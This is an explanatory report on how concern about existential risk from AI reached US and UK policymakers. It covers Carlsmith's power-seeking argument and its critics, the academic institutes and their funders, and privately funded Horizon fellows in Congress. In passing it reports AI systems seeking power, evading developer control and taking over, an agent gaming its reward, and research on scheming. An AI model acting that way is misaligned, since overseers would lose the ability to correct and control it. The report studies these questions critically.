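# How concern about existential risk from AI reached policymakers in Washington and London, and the role of the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit

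## What existential risk from AI means, and how outsiders advise the two governments

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or leave people permanently without power over their own future. Philosophers and a few computer scientists wrote about it for years before governments took much interest. Between about 2015 and 2023, the idea spread from a few university institutes and their donors to people advising the governments in Washington and London. In November 2023, the British government put it on the agenda of an international summit at Bletchley Park. People still dispute how it got onto the agenda and whether it belonged there.

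### Existential, catastrophic and present harms

The standard definition of existential risk comes from *Existential Risks*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is a personal and endurable loss, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war, however horrible, is not an existential risk because humanity could eventually recover.

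The second half of the definition matters for AI because one feared outcome is a world in which people survive but AI systems hold the power. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, allowed for such cases by listing four classes of existential risk: extinction, permanent stagnation, a mature civilisation with an irreparable flaw, and one that starts well but later falls into permanent ruin.

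Catastrophic risk is a looser term for harm on a very large scale that need not threaten the species. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field, acknowledges that scholars have no single precise definition of global catastrophic risk, so legislators have written their own. In the U.S. Code (2022), Congress defined it as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and reserved "existential risk" for human extinction. If humanity survived but became permanently powerless, that would therefore be an existential catastrophe for Bostrom but only a global catastrophe under American law. California set a far lower threshold in *California SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, which defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property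 damage. The incident must involve an AI model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

Fifty casualties is about eight orders of magnitude fewer than the whole human population. A politician who worries about terrorism but has no opinion on extinction can vote for a text about "catastrophic risk", so the phrase alone is poor evidence of what its drafters believed. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), the centre Bostrom founded at Oxford, called "existential risk" jargon and recommended "extinction risk" for some purposes because everyone would understand it.

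Other harms from AI are already happening, including biased decisions, surveillance and fraud with cloned voices. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after facial-recognition software wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to footage from a shop. Nothing has yet occurred on the scale of a catastrophe, such as a pathogen designed with an AI model's help that killed ten million people before the world recovered. The catastrophe would be existential if, for example, AI systems permanently took over the economy and the armed forces.

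### The argument, and where sceptics reject it

In a scenario from Bostrom's 2002 paper, someone tells a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Its designers gave it a goal but left out everything else they cared about, so it could do this without hating anyone.

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worked this up into six premises with a deadline of 2070. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, the main funder in this history, which Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna chiefly finance and which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the premises more briefly. Condensed further, the argument has five steps:

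1. Developers will be able to build AI systems that outdo the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. The systems will make and carry out plans and will understand what power would let them do. Developers will have strong incentives to build them.
2. Nobody will be able to specify the systems' goals exactly. A system that never seeks power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than one that sometimes would but looks good enough to deploy.
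3. Some of the flawed systems will try to gain and keep power over people, because power helps with almost any goal.
4. Enough of these attempts will succeed, singly or together, that humanity permanently loses control.
5. That loss would be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of the premises' probabilities. Six premises at 60 per cent each, for instance, would give just under 5 per cent. His own estimate in 2021 was about 5 per cent by 2070, which he called highly unstable. He raised it to above 10 per cent in May 2022. Refuting any one premise would defeat this argument, but Carlsmith presents it as one of several versions of the worry.

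In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes which steps of the argument different critics reject. Some reject the first step, doubting that such machines are feasible, at least by 2070. For the second step, engineers have many small examples of misfiring goals. In one, an agent rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad accepts these examples but denies that they scale up, because current language models understand much of what a literal instruction omits. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is evidence of how a chatbot answers, but it leaves open how a system behaves when it acts on its own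 for long periods.

His main target is the third step, whose premise is known as instrumental convergence. Thorstad thinks people slide from the weak claim that power would help with many goals to the very strong claim that many agents will actually pursue power, to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, used decision theory and reached a more mixed verdict. He found some truth in instrumental convergence but doubted its use for prediction, because ranking an agent's options by power often requires knowing the agent's goals. He concluded that it predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which are the agents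 that worry people most.

Some doubts about the fourth step are more practical. One popular objection, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) labels "checkpoints for intervention", is that people would have chances to step in along the way. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, described how his team assumed an AI wanted to kill everyone and asked whether it could. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, though a combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone it reached. A few hundred megatons of the most potent greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. Vermeer judged that causing extinction would be "immensely challenging" but not absurd. His team asked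 only about extinction, so its result does not rule out the permanent loss of power that Carlsmith describes.

Fewer people contest the last step. Those who contest it argue that a world without humans need not be worse, for example because people who never exist lose nothing.

Nobody has observed the whole chain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which reviewed the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. According to the report, expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly", and the systems of early 2026 showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at the level that would enable it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) cites systems that used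 limited abilities to undermine human control in certain scenarios, and classes this as evidence about component capabilities. Its definition of loss of control also includes people passively ceding control. Thorstad's objection to the third step does not apply to that scenario, because it can happen without any machine seeking power.

### Effective altruism and longtermism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to find how money and careers can do the most good. An Agence France-Presse explainer in The Standard traces its roots to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that if we ought to ruin our clothes to save a drowning child, we ought also to make sacrifices for strangers abroad. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance to found GiveWell, which assesses how much good charities do. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord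 and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give at least 10 per cent of their income to fight global poverty. According to New Humanist, a magazine critical of the movement, the two men also started the Centre for Effective Altruism that year, and GiveWell's partnership with Moskovitz's charity later produced Open Philanthropy. Effective altruists typically compare options by expected value, the worth of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Mosquito nets against malaria do well on this measure, and so do efforts against unlikely but enormous disasters, if one accepts the estimates. Global catastrophic risk became one of the movement's three big causes, alongside global poverty and farm animals.

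Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. It too grew up largely at Oxford. In 1984 the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everybody. He thought the larger difference was between the last two, because only the third outcome ends human history, whereas most people see it between the first two. Bostrom later calculated that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it has room for about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. The calculation assumes, as Bostrom states, that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever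 it occurs. The Centre for Effective Altruism told New Humanist that longtermism and effective altruism are best viewed as separate, and that some effective altruists are not longtermists.

People can worry about AI without subscribing to either movement, and many do. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right, and a several per cent chance of disaster within a lifetime is a problem for people already born. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, came to the concern after long careers in machine learning. Others came through rationalism, an online community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that overlaps heavily with effective altruism. Affiliation can be hard to settle even for prominent people. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of effective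 altruism, although many in his personal and professional circle are close to it.

The press and critics use the terms "AI apocalypse" and "doomer," but most of the people these terms target speak of existential or catastrophic risk.

### How outside advice reaches officials

In Washington, some outsiders work inside the government temporarily. A congressional fellow joins the office of a member or a committee, often for a year, and helps prepare briefings, hearings and sometimes bills, while an outside body pays the stipend. Federal agencies can borrow staff from universities and certain nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 for up to two years, extendable to four.

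Think tanks and witnesses advise governments from outside. Sometimes the government sets the question, as when Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risk in December 2022. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried it out at RAND, in a research centre that RAND runs for the Department of Homeland Security. Outsiders also choose subjects themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), for example, is a briefing book for policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Testimony is the most visible channel because committees usually hear it in public.

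British ministers appoint special advisers, temporary civil servants who, unlike permanent officials, may give political advice. Departments also take people on secondment from companies, universities and charities. A minister can ask an outside expert to chair a taskforce or a review. Bengio chairs the international safety report under a larger version of this arrangement, in which governments nominated an advisory panel and the experts had full discretion over the content. In Parliament, select committees question witnesses and hire specialist advisers for their inquiries. All-party groups are informal clubs of members with a shared interest. They have no official powers, but they let outsiders meet legislators from several parties at once.

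The disclosure rules are uneven. They tend to reveal which organisation pays a person directly, but not which donor funds that organisation.

| Channel | Who usually pays | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional fellowship | An outside society, foundation or nonprofit | Senate supervisors report a fellow's outside pay to the ethics committee; House rules differ |
| Temporary agency assignment | The agency, the home employer or both | A written agreement sets out the pay; federal conflict-of-interest law applies, and many financial disclosures stay confidential |
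| US think tank | Government contracts, foundations, companies, individuals | Most public charities need not publish their donors' names |
| Congressional testimony | The witness or an employer | House witnesses disclose relevant federal grants and foreign-government payments; private donations fall outside the rule |
| UK special adviser | The taxpayer | The government publishes yearly numbers and costs; advisers declare interests to their department |
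| UK secondment | The department, the home employer or both | Secondees declare interests to the department; publication is not automatic |
| UK expert chair | Usually the department; some serve unpaid | Terms of appointment govern the declaration of interests |
| Select committee | Witnesses or their employers; Parliament pays specialist advisers | Committees publish most evidence and their advisers' declared interests |
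| All-party group | Often an outside body that funds or supplies the secretariat | A public register lists outside benefits above £1,500 a year |

### Chronology, 2005 to 2026

- **2005:** Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- **2009:** Ord and MacAskill launch Giving What We Can.
- **December 2015:** Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others found OpenAI, with protection against dangerous AI among their stated reasons.
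- **December 2022:** Congress orders a federal assessment of global catastrophic risk.
- **May 2023:** Hundreds of prominent people sign a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, two months after the Future of Life Institute's open letter for a pause, as Brookings recounts.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- **1–2 November 2023:** The British government hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
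- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- **29 September 2025:** California enacts SB 53.
- **February 2026:** Bengio and colleagues publish the latest report in the series that the nations at Bletchley mandated.

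## How elite universities became the base of an expert community

A minister who wants advice on vaccines or bridges can call on an established profession. For existential risk from AI no such profession existed in 2015, and many of the people whom Washington and London later consulted had come through a few institutes at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford. Political scientists would ask whether these people form an epistemic community. Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal International Organization, defined one as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. The members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

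- **values**, which give them a reason to act;
- **causal beliefs** about what produces the problem, and so about which policies would help;
- **standards of validity**, their own tests of what counts as knowledge in their field;
- **a policy enterprise**, meaning a set of problems to which they apply their skills, presumably because they think people will be better off for it.

Haas thought such groups gain influence when officials are uncertain, often after a shock. The experts explain how the problem works and what each policy would probably do, which can change how officials see their own interests. If members then get government posts, their views may outlast the crisis. Haas also acknowledged that some officials may consult experts for more cynical reasons, to justify a policy they have already chosen or to share the blame if it fails.

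Members of a lobby may share values and a policy aim without agreeing on how the world works. Haas argued that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence contradicted their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. In the international arguments over whaling, he classed the whale scientists as an epistemic community, the whaling industry's managers as an economic interest group and the environmentalists as a lobby for a cause. Academic disciplines fall outside the definition because their members have no common goal. Economists share methods and knowledge, but only a subgroup, such as the Keynesians, might qualify.

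Later researchers mostly applied the idea to groups of scientists. Cross (2013) considered this too narrow in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*. AI safety, the field that grew up around existential risk from AI, began with philosophers and self-taught writers as much as with scientists.

### The institutes

The oldest organisation in this history, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was not part of a university. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it under another name in 2000 to speed up the development of machines more capable than people at every mental task. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that its staff changed course in 2005, after they realised that such a machine might seriously harm people or even kill everyone. A small group of private donors paid for the work.

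Oxford gave the subject academic standing. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005, within a school endowed by James Martin, a British writer on computing. For more than a decade he discussed these questions with MIRI's members on mailing lists, and Campos and Schiff trace much of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to ideas that came out of the two organisations. Open Philanthropy later gave the institute millions of dollars. The philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and Oxford closed it in April 2024. One offshoot, the Centre for the Governance of AI, had already left. It began inside the institute in 2018 under the political scientist Allan Dafoe and became an independent nonprofit in 2021, also with Open Philanthropy's support.

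The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Tallinn provided the initial funding. Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, sat in the House of Lords, so the centre had a connection to Westminster from the start.

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative grew out of a class for first-year students on preventing human extinction. Steve Luby, a professor of medicine and infectious disease, and Paul Edwards, who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, developed the class in 2018. It covered pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear winter and advanced AI. Edwards expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but found that some cared more about machines destroying mankind. Open Philanthropy gave the two men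 more than $1.5 million to launch the initiative, which supports student research, holds an annual conference and sponsors a student group.

These places supplied governments with terms, reports and advisers. MIRI and the Oxford institute promoted the terms "alignment" (making an AI system pursue what people intend) and "corrigibility" (a system's readiness to let people correct it). Campos and Schiff see the international workshops on AI safety and the American AI Safety Institute as signs that this vocabulary reached policy. It probably did, though officials can use the word "alignment" without believing that misaligned machines will kill people. In 2018 researchers from the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, OpenAI and elsewhere published a report on malicious uses of AI, which dealt more with criminals and hostile states than with rogue machines. Some of the British government's advisers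 later came from the same circle.

The ideas also reached companies early. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, MIRI's lead donor, who became the company's first investor. DeepMind is now Google's main AI laboratory. A government that sought a second opinion from industry could therefore find people who were familiar with the same ideas.

### Student groups and their money

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016. Karnofsky, who had moved from GiveWell to help run the foundation, wrote at the time that people had little status or money to gain by working on it. The foundation set out to bring young people into the field. The Washington Post reported in July 2023 that Open Philanthropy alone had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing talent to fight rogue AI. The money paid for student clubs, think tanks, research, scholarships, prize competitions and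 YouTube channels.

A new fellowship paid undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 towards health insurance and up to $100,000 for their group's costs, so a single group could cost almost $195,000 a year. The Post counted AI safety groups that had appeared in the previous year and a half on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, and elsewhere reported that Open Philanthropy supported "dozens" of clubs. The clubs taught machine learning and helped members find work at AI start-ups and safety nonprofits.

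One of the organisers, Gabriel Mukobi, was a Stanford student who took a gap year during the pandemic. At the time he cared most about ending animal farming, and when he first heard that AI might wipe out humanity he found it hard to believe. He joined the university's effective altruism club, and by 2022 progress in AI had made the warnings look prescient. That summer he announced the Stanford AI Alignment group in a blog post with a drawing of a tree, in which the soil was a broad group of students, the roots were the most promising of them, and the trunk was the pipeline that would carry them upwards. Because some people thought the field disreputable, he wrote that the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors".

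In September Mukobi emailed the student lists about a student-taught seminar that counted for course credit. He offered free bubble tea and warned of human extinction, but did not mention effective altruism or longtermism. By mid-2023, 100 students had completed the group's introductory and intermediate discussions. Mukobi had graduated and was moving on to a master's degree in computer science.

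Mukobi's is only one case, and reporters chose it, but it suggests that the money could help people act on the argument but not make them believe it. He came to believe it through a club and the news about AI, before he had a group to run. Grants gave people like him time, space, books to give away, and a clearer route from belief to a job.

Funding has grown since. Soon after Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reported that the foundation had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI", including nonprofits, universities and individual researchers. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. The $205 million works out at roughly $100 million a year, compared with about $65 million a year if the earlier half-billion was given between 2016 and mid-2023, although the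 two totals may cover different kinds of grant. *Closing the Gap*, an unofficial estimate by the blogger bradleclerc, gives fairly similar figures. It puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety at $50–63 million in 2024, out of $110–130 million from all outside funders, and projects that the foundation's spending would pass $130 million in 2025. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund came second, with about $152 million since 2019.

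Demand for places has risen even faster. Applications to the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have increased about twentyfold over three years, and Transformer describes admission as nearly as competitive as Harvard's.

### How well AI safety fits the definition

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) call AI safety an epistemic community in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton began their research in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field. She told the philosophy podcast Overthink, in *Episode 101*, that they started by looking at the grants his FTX Future Fund made and also looked at 80,000 Hours, a careers site for effective altruists.

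They then analysed how the community keeps itself going through four activities that make and spread its ideas: web forums together with career advice, AI forecasts, safety research, and prize competitions. To illustrate, they imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers on the forums in the evenings. They conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one community, whose recruitment and research strengthen each other. Since its members now work throughout companies, universities and policy organisations, its ideas will keep reaching public debate.

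The study's description is convincing, and Mukobi's path resembles the imaginary student's. But the resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ahmed told Overthink that her team's work had partly inspired the Post's reporting. The study also doesn't compare AI safety with other communities, such as AI ethics, which focuses on present harms like biased algorithms. Readers therefore can't tell from it whether AI safety is unusually good at recruiting people like its existing members or whether most young fields work this way.

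Ahmed and her colleagues also do not apply Haas's full definition. They define an epistemic community as one with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge, omitting his criteria of shared causal beliefs and a common policy enterprise. The field fits his stricter definition less well.

People in AI safety broadly agree that preventing an AI catastrophe matters a great deal, but not all for the same philosophical reasons. Princeton CITP, where Ahmed worked, described a companion project on what alignment researchers do in their jobs. She found most of her interviewees "very earnest", though some were neither effective altruists nor longtermists. The field's boundary is also disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that includes any research aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find it appealing but at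 odds with how many safety researchers and organisations talk. Taken literally, it would include much of AI ethics.

MIRI and the Oxford institute shared the causal beliefs that alignment was an extremely difficult technical problem and that AI progress would probably accelerate sharply at some point. Agreement weakened as the field grew. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 specialists what would happen, what might prevent a catastrophe, and which research would help most or could backfire. The interviewer told them to rely on their own views rather than defer to others, which should have brought out differences that a public statement would hide. The specialists shared the worry but were more divided than an outsider might infer, and agreed much less on how a catastrophe would come about.

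People who study existential risk from AI can count as an expert community even though the catastrophe they warn about has never happened. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, studied the American experts behind nuclear arms control, whose theories and abstract models shaped what leaders expected of a nuclear war that nobody had fought. Those experts had more evidence to start from, however, because everyone knew what one bomb could do to a city.

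The community has plenty of standards of validity, including forum comments, numerical forecasts and an informal habit of stating one's "P(doom)", the probability that advanced AI will end badly. These are enough to meet Peter Haas's definition of an epistemic community, which requires only internal standards because he doubted that universal tests existed. Another political scientist, Ernst Haas, wanted such communities to submit their beliefs to outside tests. Under Peter Haas's definition, a group can qualify and still be wrong, so both critics and admirers can call AI safety an epistemic community.

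The field meets the test of a shared policy enterprise if the test is read loosely, since everyone is working on roughly the same problem. In 2024, Ahmed described the community as very divided on what governments should do. Some wanted to halt AI development until proper safeguards existed, while others worked for the companies developing it.

Haas's definition also begins with *recognised* expertise, which the field lacked for most of this history. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off people who worked on existential risk as "very fringe". Campos and Schiff note a related criticism, that only a minority of MIRI's and the Oxford institute's members had a background in technical AI research. By 2023 the field had most of the features on Haas's list, but it gained recognition last.

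Haas's test of withdrawal is harder to apply. Experts should heed contrary evidence that a lobby would ignore, but he observed that a community's jobs, networks and friendships discourage members from recanting. In 2024 Ahmed wondered what people who expected either disaster or utopia within three to five years would say once that time had passed. That would be a fair test for those who made such forecasts, but Carlsmith's forecast, which runs to 2070, will take longer to test.

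### The charge of insularity

Edwards became a critic of the community his own initiative had helped build. He noticed that writers on its forums revised their work in response to comments, much as they would under peer review. He told the Post that the results were very readable but that outside experts did not check them, so "the academic world is being cut out."

The forums have their own ways of screening contributors. *From paperclips to bombs* describes how moderators on LessWrong, the rationalists' main site, read every newcomer's first contributions, and how members vote posts up or down. LessWrong's more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, requires newcomers to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities had given him for avoiding the usual machine-learning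 venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write papers for those venues, they were too busy, and nobody wanted to write them.

Critics add that the field selects people for their beliefs and draws them from a narrow social group. Mukobi, for example, preferred students to "unaligned" professors, and Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, likened academics' suspicion of the field to how one feels about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". According to *From paperclips to bombs*, over half of LessWrong's members work in computing, about two-thirds are atheists, and a similar share believe that consequences decide whether an act is right. These figures cover only one website, but Transformer reports that people in the field are also concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers, funders and company staff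 may be friends, housemates or couples.

A more serious complaint is that insularity damages the research. Academics who study language processing say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, often rediscover methods that already exist. In a 2025 paper that Transformer quotes, researchers criticised work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its makers did not intend. They compared it to the experiments of 50 years ago in which scientists tried to teach apes language and read too much into the results. They warned that a small, close-knit set of authors who already expect rogue behaviour may be too ready to find it. They wanted better experiments because they took the risk seriously.

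Defenders have a good partial answer to the criticism about peer review. Machine learning has largely abandoned journals for papers that researchers post online before review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months, in which time the leading models may change. Reviewers have so much unpaid work that some hand it to ChatGPT, a practice one major conference has condemned. Critics sometimes rely on friendly reviewers too. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the editors of the special issue that carried Ahmed's paper said that its contributors had reviewed one another's work, after several had struggled to publish it elsewhere. A hostile expert review is still better than a forum comment, but it was seldom the alternative.

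The field has also moved closer to ordinary academia. Stuart Russell, an established computer scientist, founded a centre for safe AI at Berkeley in 2016, and Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, which have no trouble finding students. At Stanford, Edwards told the Post in 2023 that a new postdoctoral fellow would teach alignment in the computer science department the following semester. It would be "a regular Stanford class", unlike Mukobi's seminar, which students had run. A university that takes over the teaching can expose students to sceptics, but this does not mean that it reviews the research.

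The strongest reply is that senior scientists shared the concern. Bengio signed the open letter for a pause in March 2023, and Hinton left Google that May to warn about AI. Both could get a hearing without a student fellowship. Luby, who also found the arguments persuasive, said people didn't have to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns. Even Edwards came to accept after ChatGPT that people should work on AI safety, while still thinking climate change was the bigger threat and dismissing the idea of AI taking over the computers it would need.

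Ahmed told UCLA DataX, in *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, that around a fifth of the people on TIME magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI came from the safety field, and that readers could mistake their views for those of experts in general. She also objected that philanthropists pay to place journalists in major newsrooms, and that some of these journalists arrive with the field's assumptions.

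Insularity makes the community's agreement weaker evidence, but it is a poor reason to conclude that the community is wrong, since a small group of friends can be right about something everyone else has missed. Ten researchers who read the same forum, learned from the same syllabus and depend on the same donor are not ten independent sources, so an official who hears the same warning from all of them has learned less than it seems. Hinton and Bengio came from outside that circle, so a warning from either of them adds more.

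## Privately funded fellows in Washington and the question of conflict of interest

By 2023, a senator who could not afford to hire an AI specialist could borrow one for free. In several important offices, Open Philanthropy paid the specialist's salary, and it also funded much of the student recruitment on American campuses. Critics called this a conflict of interest. The foundation denied it, and part of the dispute was over what the phrase means.

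A person has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to judge something well and a secondary interest that might bias their judgement. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict as soon as the company appears in her court, even if she would rule fairly. Likewise, an adviser can be sincere and give good advice and still have a conflict of interest.

The secondary interest can be financial, such as shares, a salary or the hope of a job. It can also be institutional. If a think tank needs its largest donor to renew a grant, its staff may avoid annoying that donor even though none of them would gain personally. It is less clear whether an ideological interest, meaning commitment to a cause, should count. Everyone who knows a subject well has opinions about it, and if strong opinions counted as a conflict of interest, no senator could find an adviser without one. The worry makes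 more sense when a donor pays only for advisers who already share the donor's opinions, because the senator's office then meets a selected sample of experts and may assume they represent the whole field.

### How a Horizon fellowship works

Most of the criticism has been directed at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI and then helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled meeting people who understood the technology but were risky to hire because they had never worked in policy. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to try a fellowship for them. Its grant record for January 2022 lists the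 cost of the first 15 fellows as $2,869,940. Horizon became a separate organisation in 2022 and took over the programme.

Applicants to the first round sent Open Philanthropy a CV, a personal statement, a short essay and up to 200 words on their motivation. They needed expertise or a demonstrated interest in AI, biosecurity or a related field, but did not need policy experience. Fellows now get about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how Washington works and how to write for policymakers.

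Fellows then look for a host. Horizon introduces them to offices and think tanks, and each side interviews the other. In the first round, fellows bound for an agency or think tank had to leave the programme if they had not found a host within two months. Zwetsloot says Horizon does not direct people to particular congressional offices.

An office that hosts a fellow gets a full-time worker whose salary someone else pays. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows this in federal agencies. Journalists often write that the Act also covers Capitol Hill, but fellows there normally serve under House and Senate rules. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000, plus help with health insurance. Zwetsloot did not want to pay much more, because that would attract people who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

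Most placements last a year and can be extended for a second year. According to the 2021 call, congressional fellows could expect to do research, brief members, prepare for hearings, build coalitions and draft legislation. Horizon helps fellows find a permanent job at the end.

Ten of the first 15 fellows went to think tanks, three to agencies and only two to the Senate. By July 2026 the programme had grown to more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a notice for the 2027 cohort. Most stay in the field. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated assessment by a donor adviser that recommends the institute, found that all who had finished were still in policy or public service. Rise, a careers site that carried Horizon's 2025 advertisement, reports that more than 90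 per cent of alumni are in full-time roles. Both figures come from parties who want the programme to look good, though even a somewhat lower rate would be high.

Since April 2025 the Horizon Institute for Public Service has also run a part-time Career Accelerator for people seeking jobs in AI policy. The program offers participants career grants of up to $100,000, according to Horizon's early 2026 job advertisement *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*.

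### Who pays Horizon

Horizon's income was $11.9 million in 2022, $4.4 million in 2023 and $13.1 million in 2024, according to Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a digest of Horizon's tax returns. Horizon spent $5.2 million in 2024 and ended the year with almost $20 million in reserve.

A reporter asked Zwetsloot in 2023 what share of the money still came from Open Philanthropy, and he did not answer. The public copy of Horizon's 2022 return omits its donors' names. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which collects donors' own returns, lists a grant of $11,837,990 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and one of $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Together they come to $11,937,990, exactly Horizon's income for 2022. Grantable dates the larger grant to 2023, but Horizon's total income that year was less than half the size of the grant.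 Horizon therefore almost certainly started as an independent organisation with money from one couple and the organisation they funded.

The later money is harder to trace because about $17.7 million of the $30.1 million that Grantable lists came through donor-advised funds. In these funds, a donor recommends grants from an account at a large charity, and the tax returns list the charity but not the donor. Horizon told the Chronicle that the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation also supported it, and fundsforNGOs, a directory of donors, reports that Horizon accepts no government or corporate money. The public cannot tell how much of the rest came from people close to Open Philanthropy or to an AI company.

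### Politico's investigation and the wider grants

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* brought the programme to public attention. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was preparing AI legislation with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and each of those three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed that companies should need a licence to develop advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on two committees that would handle AI bills. At least two fellows attended a Senate forum with technology executives that was closed to the press and the public.

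Politico also found a recruitment document that Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022. It invited applications from people who shared the foundation's interest in "global catastrophic risks" and the long-term effects of technology. It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. By the time of the investigation, the sentence about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship.

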